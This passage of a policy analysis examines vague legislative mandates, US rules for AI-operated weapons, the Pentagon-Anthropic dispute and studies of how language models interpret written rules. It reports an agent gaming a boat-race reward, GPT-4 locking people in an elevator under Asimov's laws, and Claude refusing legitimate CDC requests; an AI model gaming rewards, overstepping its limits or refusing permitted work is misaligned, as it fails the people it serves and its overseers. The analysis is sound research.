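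The panel found that different parts of a mission may interpret an ambiguous mandate differently. It also found that armed groups opposed to a peace agreement may take unclear wording as a sign that the Council is not fully committed, and that ambiguity can hide a disagreement among Council members until a crisis revives it, just when they need to act quickly. The panel accepted that political compromise was often useful, but advised the Council not to send a mission into danger with unclear instructions.

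The mandate for Srebrenica, a Bosnian town that the Council had declared a "safe area", was ambiguous. Resolution 836 of June 1993 authorized the peacekeepers to "deter attacks" on the safe areas. It also allowed them to use force in reply to bombardment or armed incursions, but only "acting in self-defence". A commander could read this as permission to defend the town or only as permission to defend the peacekeepers. Canadian troops served there before Dutch troops replaced them. According to Saideman and Auerswald, the Canadians left because they foresaw what would happen and knew that Canadian and United Nations restrictions would keep them from responding. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town and murdered more than 7,000 men and boys.

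The mandate's wording was only part of the reason Srebrenica fell. The United Nations Secretariat had estimated that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000 additional troops, but the Council approved 7,600. The lightly armed Dutch battalion might have failed even with a clear order to defend the town. The Brahimi panel wanted peacekeepers who witnessed violence against civilians to assume they had authority to stop it, but it also warned that a general promise of protection would raise expectations that missions lacked the resources to meet.

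The panel recommended that mandates specify a mission's authority to use force, and that the Council leave a resolution for a large mission in draft until governments had promised the troops. The UN Security Council (2000) had a working group consider the proposals over ten formal meetings. The panel did not count vague mandates or compare them with how far Council members disagreed, so its explanation for vague mandates rests on the experience of its members and the people it consulted. Testing that explanation statistically would require measuring disagreement before each vote.

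### Who controls the troops after the vote

The difference between national caveats and United Nations mandates may depend on whether the parties to a bargain each control how their part of it is carried out. A German coalition sends one contingent under one defense minister, so a reluctant party that wants to keep those soldiers out of the south has to get the limit accepted before they leave, and it can withhold its votes until then. Governments in NATO and the United Nations send their own contingents and can restrict them later, so they risk less by accepting a broad or vague common text. Security Council members that send no troops risk even less. The Brahimi panel wanted the Council to consult countries that might send troops while writing the mandate, so that missions would be less likely to lack the forces they needed.

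In the United States, Congress and the president share control of one force, but the president directs it and can often act without a new law. An opposition Congress therefore has reason to demand detailed limits but less power to insist on them. The House faced this problem in 1983, when rejecting the $24 million cap would have left the CIA with access to more money. It obtained a complete ban in 1984, after the $24 million had run out. But a ban on US money could not stop all help to the Contras. *Iran-Contra Affair* reports that Senator Stevens said at the time that they were already getting help from elsewhere in the world.

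The evidence for this explanation is uneven. The comparison of NATO contingents supports the link between coalitions and tighter limits, but it covers only 16 countries and relies on subjective ratings. The six US laws show in some detail how lawmakers bargained, but they were prominent and disputed, so they cannot show how often military mandates are vague. The evidence that compromise makes Security Council mandates ambiguous comes mainly from expert judgment and individual failures, and missions whose unclear mandates caused no trouble are less likely to lead to an inquiry.

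## What lawmakers have written so far for AI-operated forces

Through fiscal year 2026, Congress mostly required the Pentagon to report on its use of AI and autonomous weapons. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved much more detailed rules. The committee took the rules' central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", from a Pentagon directive, so the phrase did not begin as a compromise between lawmakers.

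### The Pentagon's own rule

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets on their own. It requires that their design let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defense bill, cites the analyst Kelley Sayler's explanation that a person might assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon, which could then operate by itself. A commander could therefore satisfy the directive either by sending drones to search a valley for tanks or by approving each target.

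The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It is broad because "appropriate" lets the Pentagon ask for more judgment with some weapons than with others. It is also vague because it doesn't specify the minimum judgment needed.

The Pentagon kept the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive prohibits no particular weapon. The directive's firmest limits are procedural. Three senior officials must normally approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before deployment. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

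On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The order also told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some congressional Democrats feared the administration wanted to weaken safety rules and reduce human involvement. The directive had also come up in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic earlier that year. Because the executive can rewrite the directive without Congress, lawmakers who distrust the executive have a reason to put the rules into law.

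### Reporting duties in three defense laws

Congress had already added a duty to report on the directive in each of three annual defense laws, which Basumallik and colleagues describe:

| Fiscal year | What the Pentagon must tell Congress |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive, within 30 days |
| 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, every year through 2029 |
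| 2026 | Any waiver of the directive, within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration |

Congress passed the first two laws when Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, and Republicans held the House. It passed the third under unified Republican government. All three make later correction easier, but none restricts what a weapon may do.

The 2026 law also requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess its AI models. The team must create "governance structures" and rate models by "ultimate use case-based risk", but the law defines neither term. Congress also set no minimum performance standard for models. Basumallik and colleagues find this partly understandable, since standards in a statute could quickly become outdated. Either policy uncertainty or disagreement could therefore explain the open wording.

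The same provision requires the Pentagon to assess every "major" AI system, defined as one with at least 500 users a year. This precise threshold may exclude the riskiest systems. A powerful model that a dozen officers use to plan strikes would fall below it.

### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9. Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would add rules for autonomous weapons to permanent law. It would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight.

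The section repeats the directive's phrase and seems to define it by creating two "levels of human judgment". A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. These levels rank danger but don't specify what a person must decide at either one. Their clearest effect is on testing, since a Level 2 weapon must meet every test requirement and a Level 1 weapon must meet only the relevant ones.

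Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop its use of force at any stage of a mission and take manual control if an enemy jams it. These rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". If a contractor built a drone without a radio link to prevent jamming, operators could not recall it after launch. The Pentagon could argue that intervention is not appropriate for that design, and the contractor would then have decided, by its choice of design, whether the limit applies.

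A stricter clause, with neither qualifier, requires operators to retain a means of deactivating any weapon that behaves in an unintended or illegal way. Lawyers on opposite sides of a dispute over the drone could each cite part of the section.

Weapons must also record how they selected targets and what their operators did, in enough detail for later review. This duty applies as far as practicable, and the exception for system design does not cover it.

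The bill would require an official to verify each weapon before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. That official is the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the secretary of defense chooses, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The bill would therefore give the review process the force of law but require fewer senior approvals than the directive does. Each verification would last three years and also cover "substantially similar" weapons.

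The Pentagon's director of operational testing must make sure that the weapons work under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. Tests must check for unexpected behavior and for software changes that weaken safety features. But the Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds. That could leave the office without enough staff to carry out the required tests.

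The Pentagon must also collect reports of failures and near misses in a central repository. These include cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. Such reports could be especially valuable in an AI force, because every unit running the same software may repeat the same mistake.

The section's clearest limit bars the Pentagon from using AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, unless another statute allows it. A second ban covers monitoring people in the United States, but it exempts activities that follow applicable law, so it may add little to existing limits. The third forbids lethal force by an autonomous weapon without "appropriate levels of human judgment", an undefined phrase on which the ban depends.

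### Weapons and situations outside the rules

The main duties do not apply to ten categories of system, including mines, unarmed vehicles and supervised defenses against sudden missile attacks. The definition of an autonomous weapon may create a larger gap. A weapon does not count as autonomous solely because it tracks "a target class designated by a human operator" before or at launch. If an officer told a drone to find any tank in an area, the Pentagon might argue that the drone is not autonomous. Presidents similarly avoided the War Powers Resolution's deadline by arguing that their operations were not "hostilities".

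The whole section applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting. Read literally, its ban on monitoring people would not cover a surveillance program that has no role in targeting.

The section also must not prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. It does not define a crisis or require anyone to declare one. The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, so the Pentagon might have invoked this clause immediately if the section had been law. The section is written as a temporary measure until the technology matures, but it has no end date. Basumallik and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the directive's waivers would survive under the section.

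The bill is more exact about AI companies. Section 1634 covers contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts if they, or the developer of a model they use, have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. They must report worrying behavior by their models, such as deception or unauthorized action. If the behavior creates an acute security risk, they have 72 hours to tell the secretary, who then has seven days to tell Congress. A company that trains a model may notice a problem before any officer does, and rules for commanders would not cover that company.

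### Democratic text in a Republican bill

Most of the Senate language on autonomous weapons follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's Republican majority accepted it as part of the basic text. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats. The Senate version of that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), differs from section 1647 in several ways:

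| Subject | Kelly's bill | Committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Fielding weapons that can attack without supervision | The testing director must certify them | The under secretary, or another official the secretary chooses, must verify them |
| Simulated enemy attacks | An independent team must carry them out | Tests must consider enemy actions, but no independent team is necessary |
| Testing standards | The Pentagon must publish them within 18 months | No duty to publish |
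| Incident reports | Congress receives a briefing at least twice a year | Congress receives only an annual report on the whole section |
| Exceptions | Supervised systems that intercept incoming threats | Ten categories, and a clause for crises and wars |
| Nuclear launch decisions | No specific rule | AI may not make them |

The committee's text is weaker than Kelly's on most of these points, but bargaining with Republicans does not explain all its loose wording. The phrase "when appropriate given system design" was already in Kelly's bill, and the committee made the duty to allow intervention slightly stricter by adding "at all stages". The table also cannot show who wanted each change, because so much of the text came from Reed and Coons.

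O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, write that Kelly's provision would effectively override the president's June order by keeping humans involved in lethal decisions, whereas the Arms Control Association describes the resulting text as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. Democrats could therefore point to human responsibility and Republicans to the goal of maximum use, much as the bargaining theory predicts. Republicans may also have accepted the text because much of it was already Pentagon policy.

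The committee left some precise proposals out of the text, including Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also introduced bills, and the Arms Control Association finds the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. Since lawmakers had clearer alternatives on these subjects, compromise is a plausible explanation for the omissions, though they could also have lacked the votes for any version.

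Distrust of the Pentagon was growing even though Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both chambers' bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes about the Iran war and the dismissal of military leaders. The Senate bill withholds some officials' travel money until they meet specified objectives. Agreement within the committee had also declined. It had approved the previous year's bill by 26 votes to 1, according to the Congressional Record published by GovInfo. Kelly voted against the 2026 bill even though it contained his own provision, citing its cost and the president's decision to go to war in defiance of Congress.

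### Scoring the Senate section

On Epstein and O'Halloran's list, section 1647 contains about four of the fourteen kinds of constraint:

| Kind of constraint | Present? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Yes | Congress receives an annual report until 2037 |
| Consultation | Yes | The reviewing official consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Executive approval | Yes | A senior official must verify each weapon |
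| Exemptions | Yes | Ten categories fall outside the main duties |
| Time limits | No | Each verification expires, but the secretary's authority does not |
| Rulemaking requirements | No | The secretary must write procedures but can choose how to do so |
| Direct oversight | No | The testing director works inside the Pentagon |
| Appointment limits | No | The secretary can choose the reviewing official |
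| Spending limits | No | The section caps no spending |
| Legislative action | No | No weapon needs approval from Congress |
| Legislative veto | No | Congress gains no special power to cancel a decision |
| Public hearings | No | The Pentagon need not hear the public |
| Appeals | No | Operators can report concerns but cannot challenge a decision |
| Compensation | No | The section provides no payments to people whom a weapon harms |

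The constraint ratio is 4 divided by 14, or 29 percent, about the average for laws under unified government. Another coder might count time limits, rulemaking and direct oversight as present, which would raise the number of constraints to seven. A stricter coder might leave out consultation, because both officials work in the Pentagon.

Counting exemptions as constraints is especially misleading for section 1647. An exemption in a pollution law usually reduces an agency's discretion by preventing it from regulating some companies, but the exemptions in section 1647 free the Pentagon itself from limits. If exemptions and consultation are not counted, only two constraints remain.

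The section has roughly eight major provisions. The general duties, design rules, reviews and testing rules give officials significant discretion, while the exceptions, prohibitions, incident repository and annual report give them little. The delegation ratio is therefore 50 percent. With four of 14 possible constraints present, the discretion score is 0.5 × 10/14, or about 36 percent. The score would be 25 percent with seven constraints and about 43 percent with two.

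All three scores fall between the 21 percent average for laws under unified government and the 50 percent average for the three defense laws. These comparisons are rough, because Epstein and O'Halloran scored whole laws from summaries. The score also uses equal weights, which obscures what matters most in this section. The annual report requirement lowers the score more than the nuclear ban does, because the report also counts as one of the four constraints. Removing "when appropriate given system design" might not change the score.

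### The House bill and the final text

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill, H.R. 8800, in June. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that "politically charged debates" about the Iran war and other subjects preceded the vote. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the committee's version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy must preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force. The House text thus leaves the Pentagon to write most of the rules, many of which are already in the Senate text.

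Republicans controlled both chambers, so party control cannot explain this difference. A compromise could combine the House's requirement to name a responsible commander with the Senate's requirements for tests and records, which would add detail without settling how much human judgment is enough.

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee. The chambers still had to agree on a final text. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on October 22, the Center for American Progress urged them to include strong limits.

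Negotiators can drop a provision even if both chambers have approved a version of it. In 2025 both chambers' bills would have given the military more freedom to repair its own equipment, but the final law left this out. Breaking Defense's *Senate passes $901B defense authorization bill with major acquisition reform push* (2025) reports that Senator Tim Kaine said he did not know why. Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports that the Senate cleared the almost 3,100-page law on December 17. If Congress does not finish the 2027 bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

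### A command that may start before the rules

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these weapons. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each military service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plans (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

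The Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June, which would train forces, develop doctrine and make sure different systems work together. But federal law already lets the president create combatant commands, so the administration does not need to wait for this bill.

If the command starts with broad powers, Congress may find them hard to reduce because the president could veto a bill limiting them, as with the permanent grant of discretion in the reservoir example. Congress would have more leverage over the command's money, because the Pentagon needs new funds every year. Congress could make some of those funds depend on completed tests or incident reports.

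### What the theory predicts for 2027

Reuters reported a Democratic victory in the midterm elections of November 2026. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will therefore face a Republican president with more power in Democratic hands. What the theory predicts depends on whether Democrats control both chambers or only the House:

| Control of Congress | Expected rules for AI forces |
|---|---|
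| Democrats hold both chambers | More limits on substance, as far as the president will accept them |
| Democrats hold the House and Republicans the Senate | Fewer new limits, with vague terms or procedures where the chambers disagree |

Even if they controlled both chambers, Democrats would usually need some Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. They could attach limits to the annual defense bill, which the president would be reluctant to veto. They might also give more power to the testing director, as Kelly proposed, and less to officials who develop weapons.

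The fiscal 2028 bill will help show why Democrats accepted the phrase "when appropriate given system design" in 2026, when they were in the minority and needed Republican support. If they remove it once they have more power, compromise was probably part of the reason it stayed in. If they keep it, they may believe that no single rule suits every weapon.

### Drafting international rules

On November 21, 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

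The governments could agree on a timetable more easily than on whether the text should be legally binding, much as the House and Senate compromised on an amount of money for the Contras in 1983. Each government could also decide later how a vague text applies to its own forces, as NATO members did in Afghanistan.

Rules can still be specific when their legal force is left open. Governments could agree that an operator must approve every attack on a person but make that rule voluntary. They could also sign a binding treaty that requires only "appropriate" human judgment.

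## How AI systems act on vague and on detailed instructions

Officials, suppliers and AI developers each interpret a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" before it affects how a weapon operates, and each can decide something that lawmakers left open.

### From the statute to the weapon

Suppose Congress enacts the phrase, and an army unit later sends AI-operated drones to search a valley for tanks. The table traces the phrase through six steps. The instructions in steps two through six are invented.

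| Step | What it might contain | Who can settle the open term |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Congress, or a court if someone brings a case |
| Department directive | A person must approve the area and the type of target | The secretary of defense or a deputy |
| Contract and system requirements | The drone shows the operator a map and a list of target types | The department's buyers and the supplier |
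| The developer's written rules for the model | The model asks for confirmation when it is unsure | The AI company |
| Training | Thousands of graded examples of when to ask | The company, through the people or models that grade the examples |
| Order in the field | "Destroy any tanks in the valley" | The commander, or the model if the order leaves the matter open |

If the directive doesn't cover a tank parked beside a school, the drone's response depends on its training. Officials may also leave basic terms in the directive undefined. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

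Training is the hardest step for an outsider to follow. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", which starts from a written list of principles. A model criticizes its own answers against a randomly chosen principle and rewrites them, and the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developers use these judgments as a reward in further training. Each judgment depends on how the model interprets the principle. If the principle is unclear, the interpretation can vary from one example to the next, and the company may not know which interpretation the finished model has learned.

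### Incomplete contracts

The comparison between AI systems and human agents under unclear instructions comes from research on contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, and argues that AI developers face the same problem. The reward function a developer uses to train a system, a formula that scores the system's behavior, leaves out things that people value.

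People use law, custom and their sense of what others would accept to fill gaps in their instructions. A soldier ordered to keep a road clear doesn't need a separate order to let an ambulance through. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can draw on these sources as people do.

Government agencies also fill gaps in this way. *Working with Statutes*, a *Texas Law Review* article, draws on 39 interviews with officials from 11 US agencies. The officials read the text closely, but they also asked what fitted their agency's mission and what would work in practice, and they considered the views of other agencies, Congress, the White House and interest groups. They were more loyal to the statute and the program built on it than to any Congress or president. The interviewees were volunteers who may have wanted to look good. Still, a legislature that gives such an agency a vague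 mandate can expect many people to discuss it before anyone acts, whereas an AI system may settle the same question in a second without consulting anyone.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over limits that Congress had not set. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for military work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

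In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Under that wording, the limits on autonomous weapons came mostly from the Pentagon's own directive, apart from the general laws of war.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

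The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a supplier set the limits. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but told its representatives that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argued that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who chooses the wrong limits, but they have no such power over a company.

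Officials also feared the software might fail them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Pentagon memo cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and its safeguards. The memo also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this episode was a misunderstanding.

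Anthropic refused the new terms on February 26. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Two federal courts reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
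| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish the company for criticizing the government | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic posed a risk under the law | No, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models | Yes, because the company shapes how each new version behaves |

The appeals case depended on an open-ended term in a 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, which the company would train. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military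 operations.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson noted that "manipulate" appears beside words such as "sabotage", which suggests deliberate deception. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat.

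The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because they apply different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

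If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on its own limits may lose its Pentagon business, and contracts will include fewer limits. Lawmakers who want a limit on AI weapons would then have more reason to write it into law themselves.

### How far models' readings diverge

He and colleagues tested how consistently AI models apply written rules. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, such as a duty to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the five judges failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in more than 85 percent.

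These figures count a case as a disagreement even if only one model dissents, so they can make the models look more divided than they were. If five judges each independently departed from the usual reading 13 percent of the time, they would disagree in about half of all cases. For them to disagree in 85 percent of cases, each would have to depart from the usual reading about 32 percent of the time, which is a serious inconsistency.

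The researchers then gave the judge models guidance on interpreting the rules. They tested twelve strategies, based on legal principles of interpretation, by applying the five rules that had caused the most disagreement to 5,000 conversations. One strategy was to read a rule narrowly, by its words, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. Disagreement was highest, or close to highest, when the models had no guidance. Many strategies reduced disagreement over some rules, but only a few reduced it over the rule on humanity's benefit.

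Without guidance, all five models tended to read rules broadly. The rules in the experiment imposed duties on the model, so reading them broadly would usually make it more careful. But the 2001 authorization to use "all necessary and appropriate force" grants power, so reading it broadly permits more force. The experiment did not test grants of power, so it does not show that the same habit would make an AI force cautious.

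He and colleagues also rewrote the rules. A model read each rule under the twelve strategies, and an automated process revised the wording to bring the twelve readings closer together. This significantly improved consistency too. But all twelve readings came from one model, Qwen2.5, which might make the same mistake under every strategy. Agreement also does not show that the drafters wanted that reading. If a legislature left a term open because its members disagreed, a company that rewrites the term for consistency settles the disagreement in one side's favor.

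### When the rules are already detailed

AI companies often give their models much longer instructions, known as model specifications. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps and contradictions in these specifications. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats, so a model must choose between doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice.

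Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. Another model scored each answer on each value, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by how widely these scores spread (their standard deviation). In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

Each company writes its own rules, so models from different companies can be expected to differ. The five OpenAI models are a better test because OpenAI had trained them all to follow the same published specification. Three models from different companies judged whether the answers complied with it, and an answer failed if most judges found it noncompliant or ambiguous. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios.

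| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | Scenarios on which they strongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative, because it shows that all five answers failed almost five times as often when they differed widely. If the rule were clear, widely differing answers should make it more likely that at least one satisfied it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification was often at fault, and they found principles in it that directly contradict each other. Alternatively, these scenarios may have been harder, so that every model made mistakes. The three judges also agreed only moderately. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70 percent of the time, partly because they read the specification's wording differently.

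The scenarios were designed to force conflicts, so such failures should be less common in ordinary use. Newer models have also surpassed those in both studies, and the exact rates have probably changed. Neither study tested weapons or military orders.

More rules can create more conflicts. Drafters who double the number of rules to remove ambiguity have about four times as many pairs to check for conflicts. A list of 56 rules contains 1,540 pairs, and a list of 112 contains 6,216. Where the specification gave no clear answer, the models' priorities also differed by company. Claude models favored ethical responsibility, for example, and OpenAI's favored efficiency. A Pentagon official who chose a supplier might thus influence how an AI force resolves conflicts in its mandate without discussing the mandate.

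A system can also satisfy an exact instruction without achieving its purpose. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained to play a boat-racing game. The score rewarded hitting targets along the course, so the agent circled in one spot, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. A military unit rewarded for the number of vehicles it destroys could fail in the same way, by attacking wrecks.

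Rules that suit one setting may fail in another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. An agency that studies dangerous diseases has legitimate reasons to ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but in a battle there might be no time to correct a rule that blocked a necessary action.

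Short, ranked rules have the opposite weakness, because a model can read too much into them. He and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the highest of which forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during an epidemic, the model locked them in the elevator to protect them. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them longer would do more harm than good. This is one conversation with an old model, but it illustrates a problem familiar from statutes, which is that a duty to prevent all harm can justify almost anything.

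### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

One proposed remedy is to make AI agents obey the law directly, whatever their instructions. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2025, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes the proposal. An AI agent would refuse to act illegally even if the action would benefit its principal, the person or organization it works for. The argument starts from the law on human agents, who must still obey the law when they act for someone else. Without that duty, a principal could profit from harm its agent caused to others.

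Human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and an AI force might lack that protection. A force that treated a statutory ban as binding, even if the president ordered otherwise, would help replace it. It would also help a legislature that distrusts the executive.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that legislators wrote existing laws for people and organizations. An action that is harmless when one person takes it may do damage when AI systems repeat it at great speed or scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI system. How to make AI systems follow the spirit of a law as well as its letter remains an open question.

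Vague mandates are a further obstacle. A system can refuse illegal attacks only if it can identify them, and a requirement for "appropriate" human judgment does not define them. If the system follows the executive's interpretation, the duty to obey the law hardly restrains the executive. If it follows its own, the company that trained it has decided what the statute means, which is the kind of private veto the Pentagon objected to. The proposal therefore works best with clear prohibitions, such as the Senate committee's ban on AI launching nuclear weapons.

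### How much discretion to grant an AI agent

In the reservoir model, the best limit equals uncertainty minus conflict. The model assumes that the president sets the agency's goals and that the legislature knows them. Both assumptions are less likely to hold when the agent is an AI.

The president may have less control over an AI agent's goals than over a loyal appointee's, because the supplier's training also shapes them. If that training brings the system closer to what Congress wants, Congress can grant more discretion. An opposition Congress might welcome supplier limits that the president resents, but it cannot rely on them, since the company can drop them in its next contract. Where "any lawful use" clauses give the executive fuller control, an opposition Congress has reason to grant less discretion.

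Lawmakers may also not know which way the system is biased. A military AI could attack too readily, or hold back when troops need its help. In the reservoir example with R at 1 meter, suppose the agent is equally likely to aim for a water level 0.6 meters too high or too low. Its average bias is zero, so a legislature that looked only at the average would set no limit, and the expected loss would be 0.36. The best limit is 0.4 meters in each direction, which reduces the loss to 0.216. The limit should therefore be as tight as it would be for a known bias of 0.6, even though the direction is unknown.

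Testing has the opposite effect. Engineers can test a model on 5,000 cases in advance, which nobody can do with a future agency head before Senate confirmation. If tests showed that the agent's bias was only 0.1 in either direction, the best limit would rise to 0.9 meters. Lawmakers could also test their own draft by giving it to several models and clarifying the terms they interpret differently.

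A system that passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a force that makes 100,000 decisions would fail about 100 times. The estimate holds only if the tests resemble the situations the force will meet, which is hard to ensure against an enemy who adapts. Each new version of the model needs new tests, because training can change how it interprets the same instructions.

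The model also assumes that the agency observes the weather correctly. AI systems can process reports from thousands of sensors faster than any human staff, which is a reason to give them more discretion. That reason doesn't apply to a system that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, because wide discretion only gives it more ways to act on the mistake.

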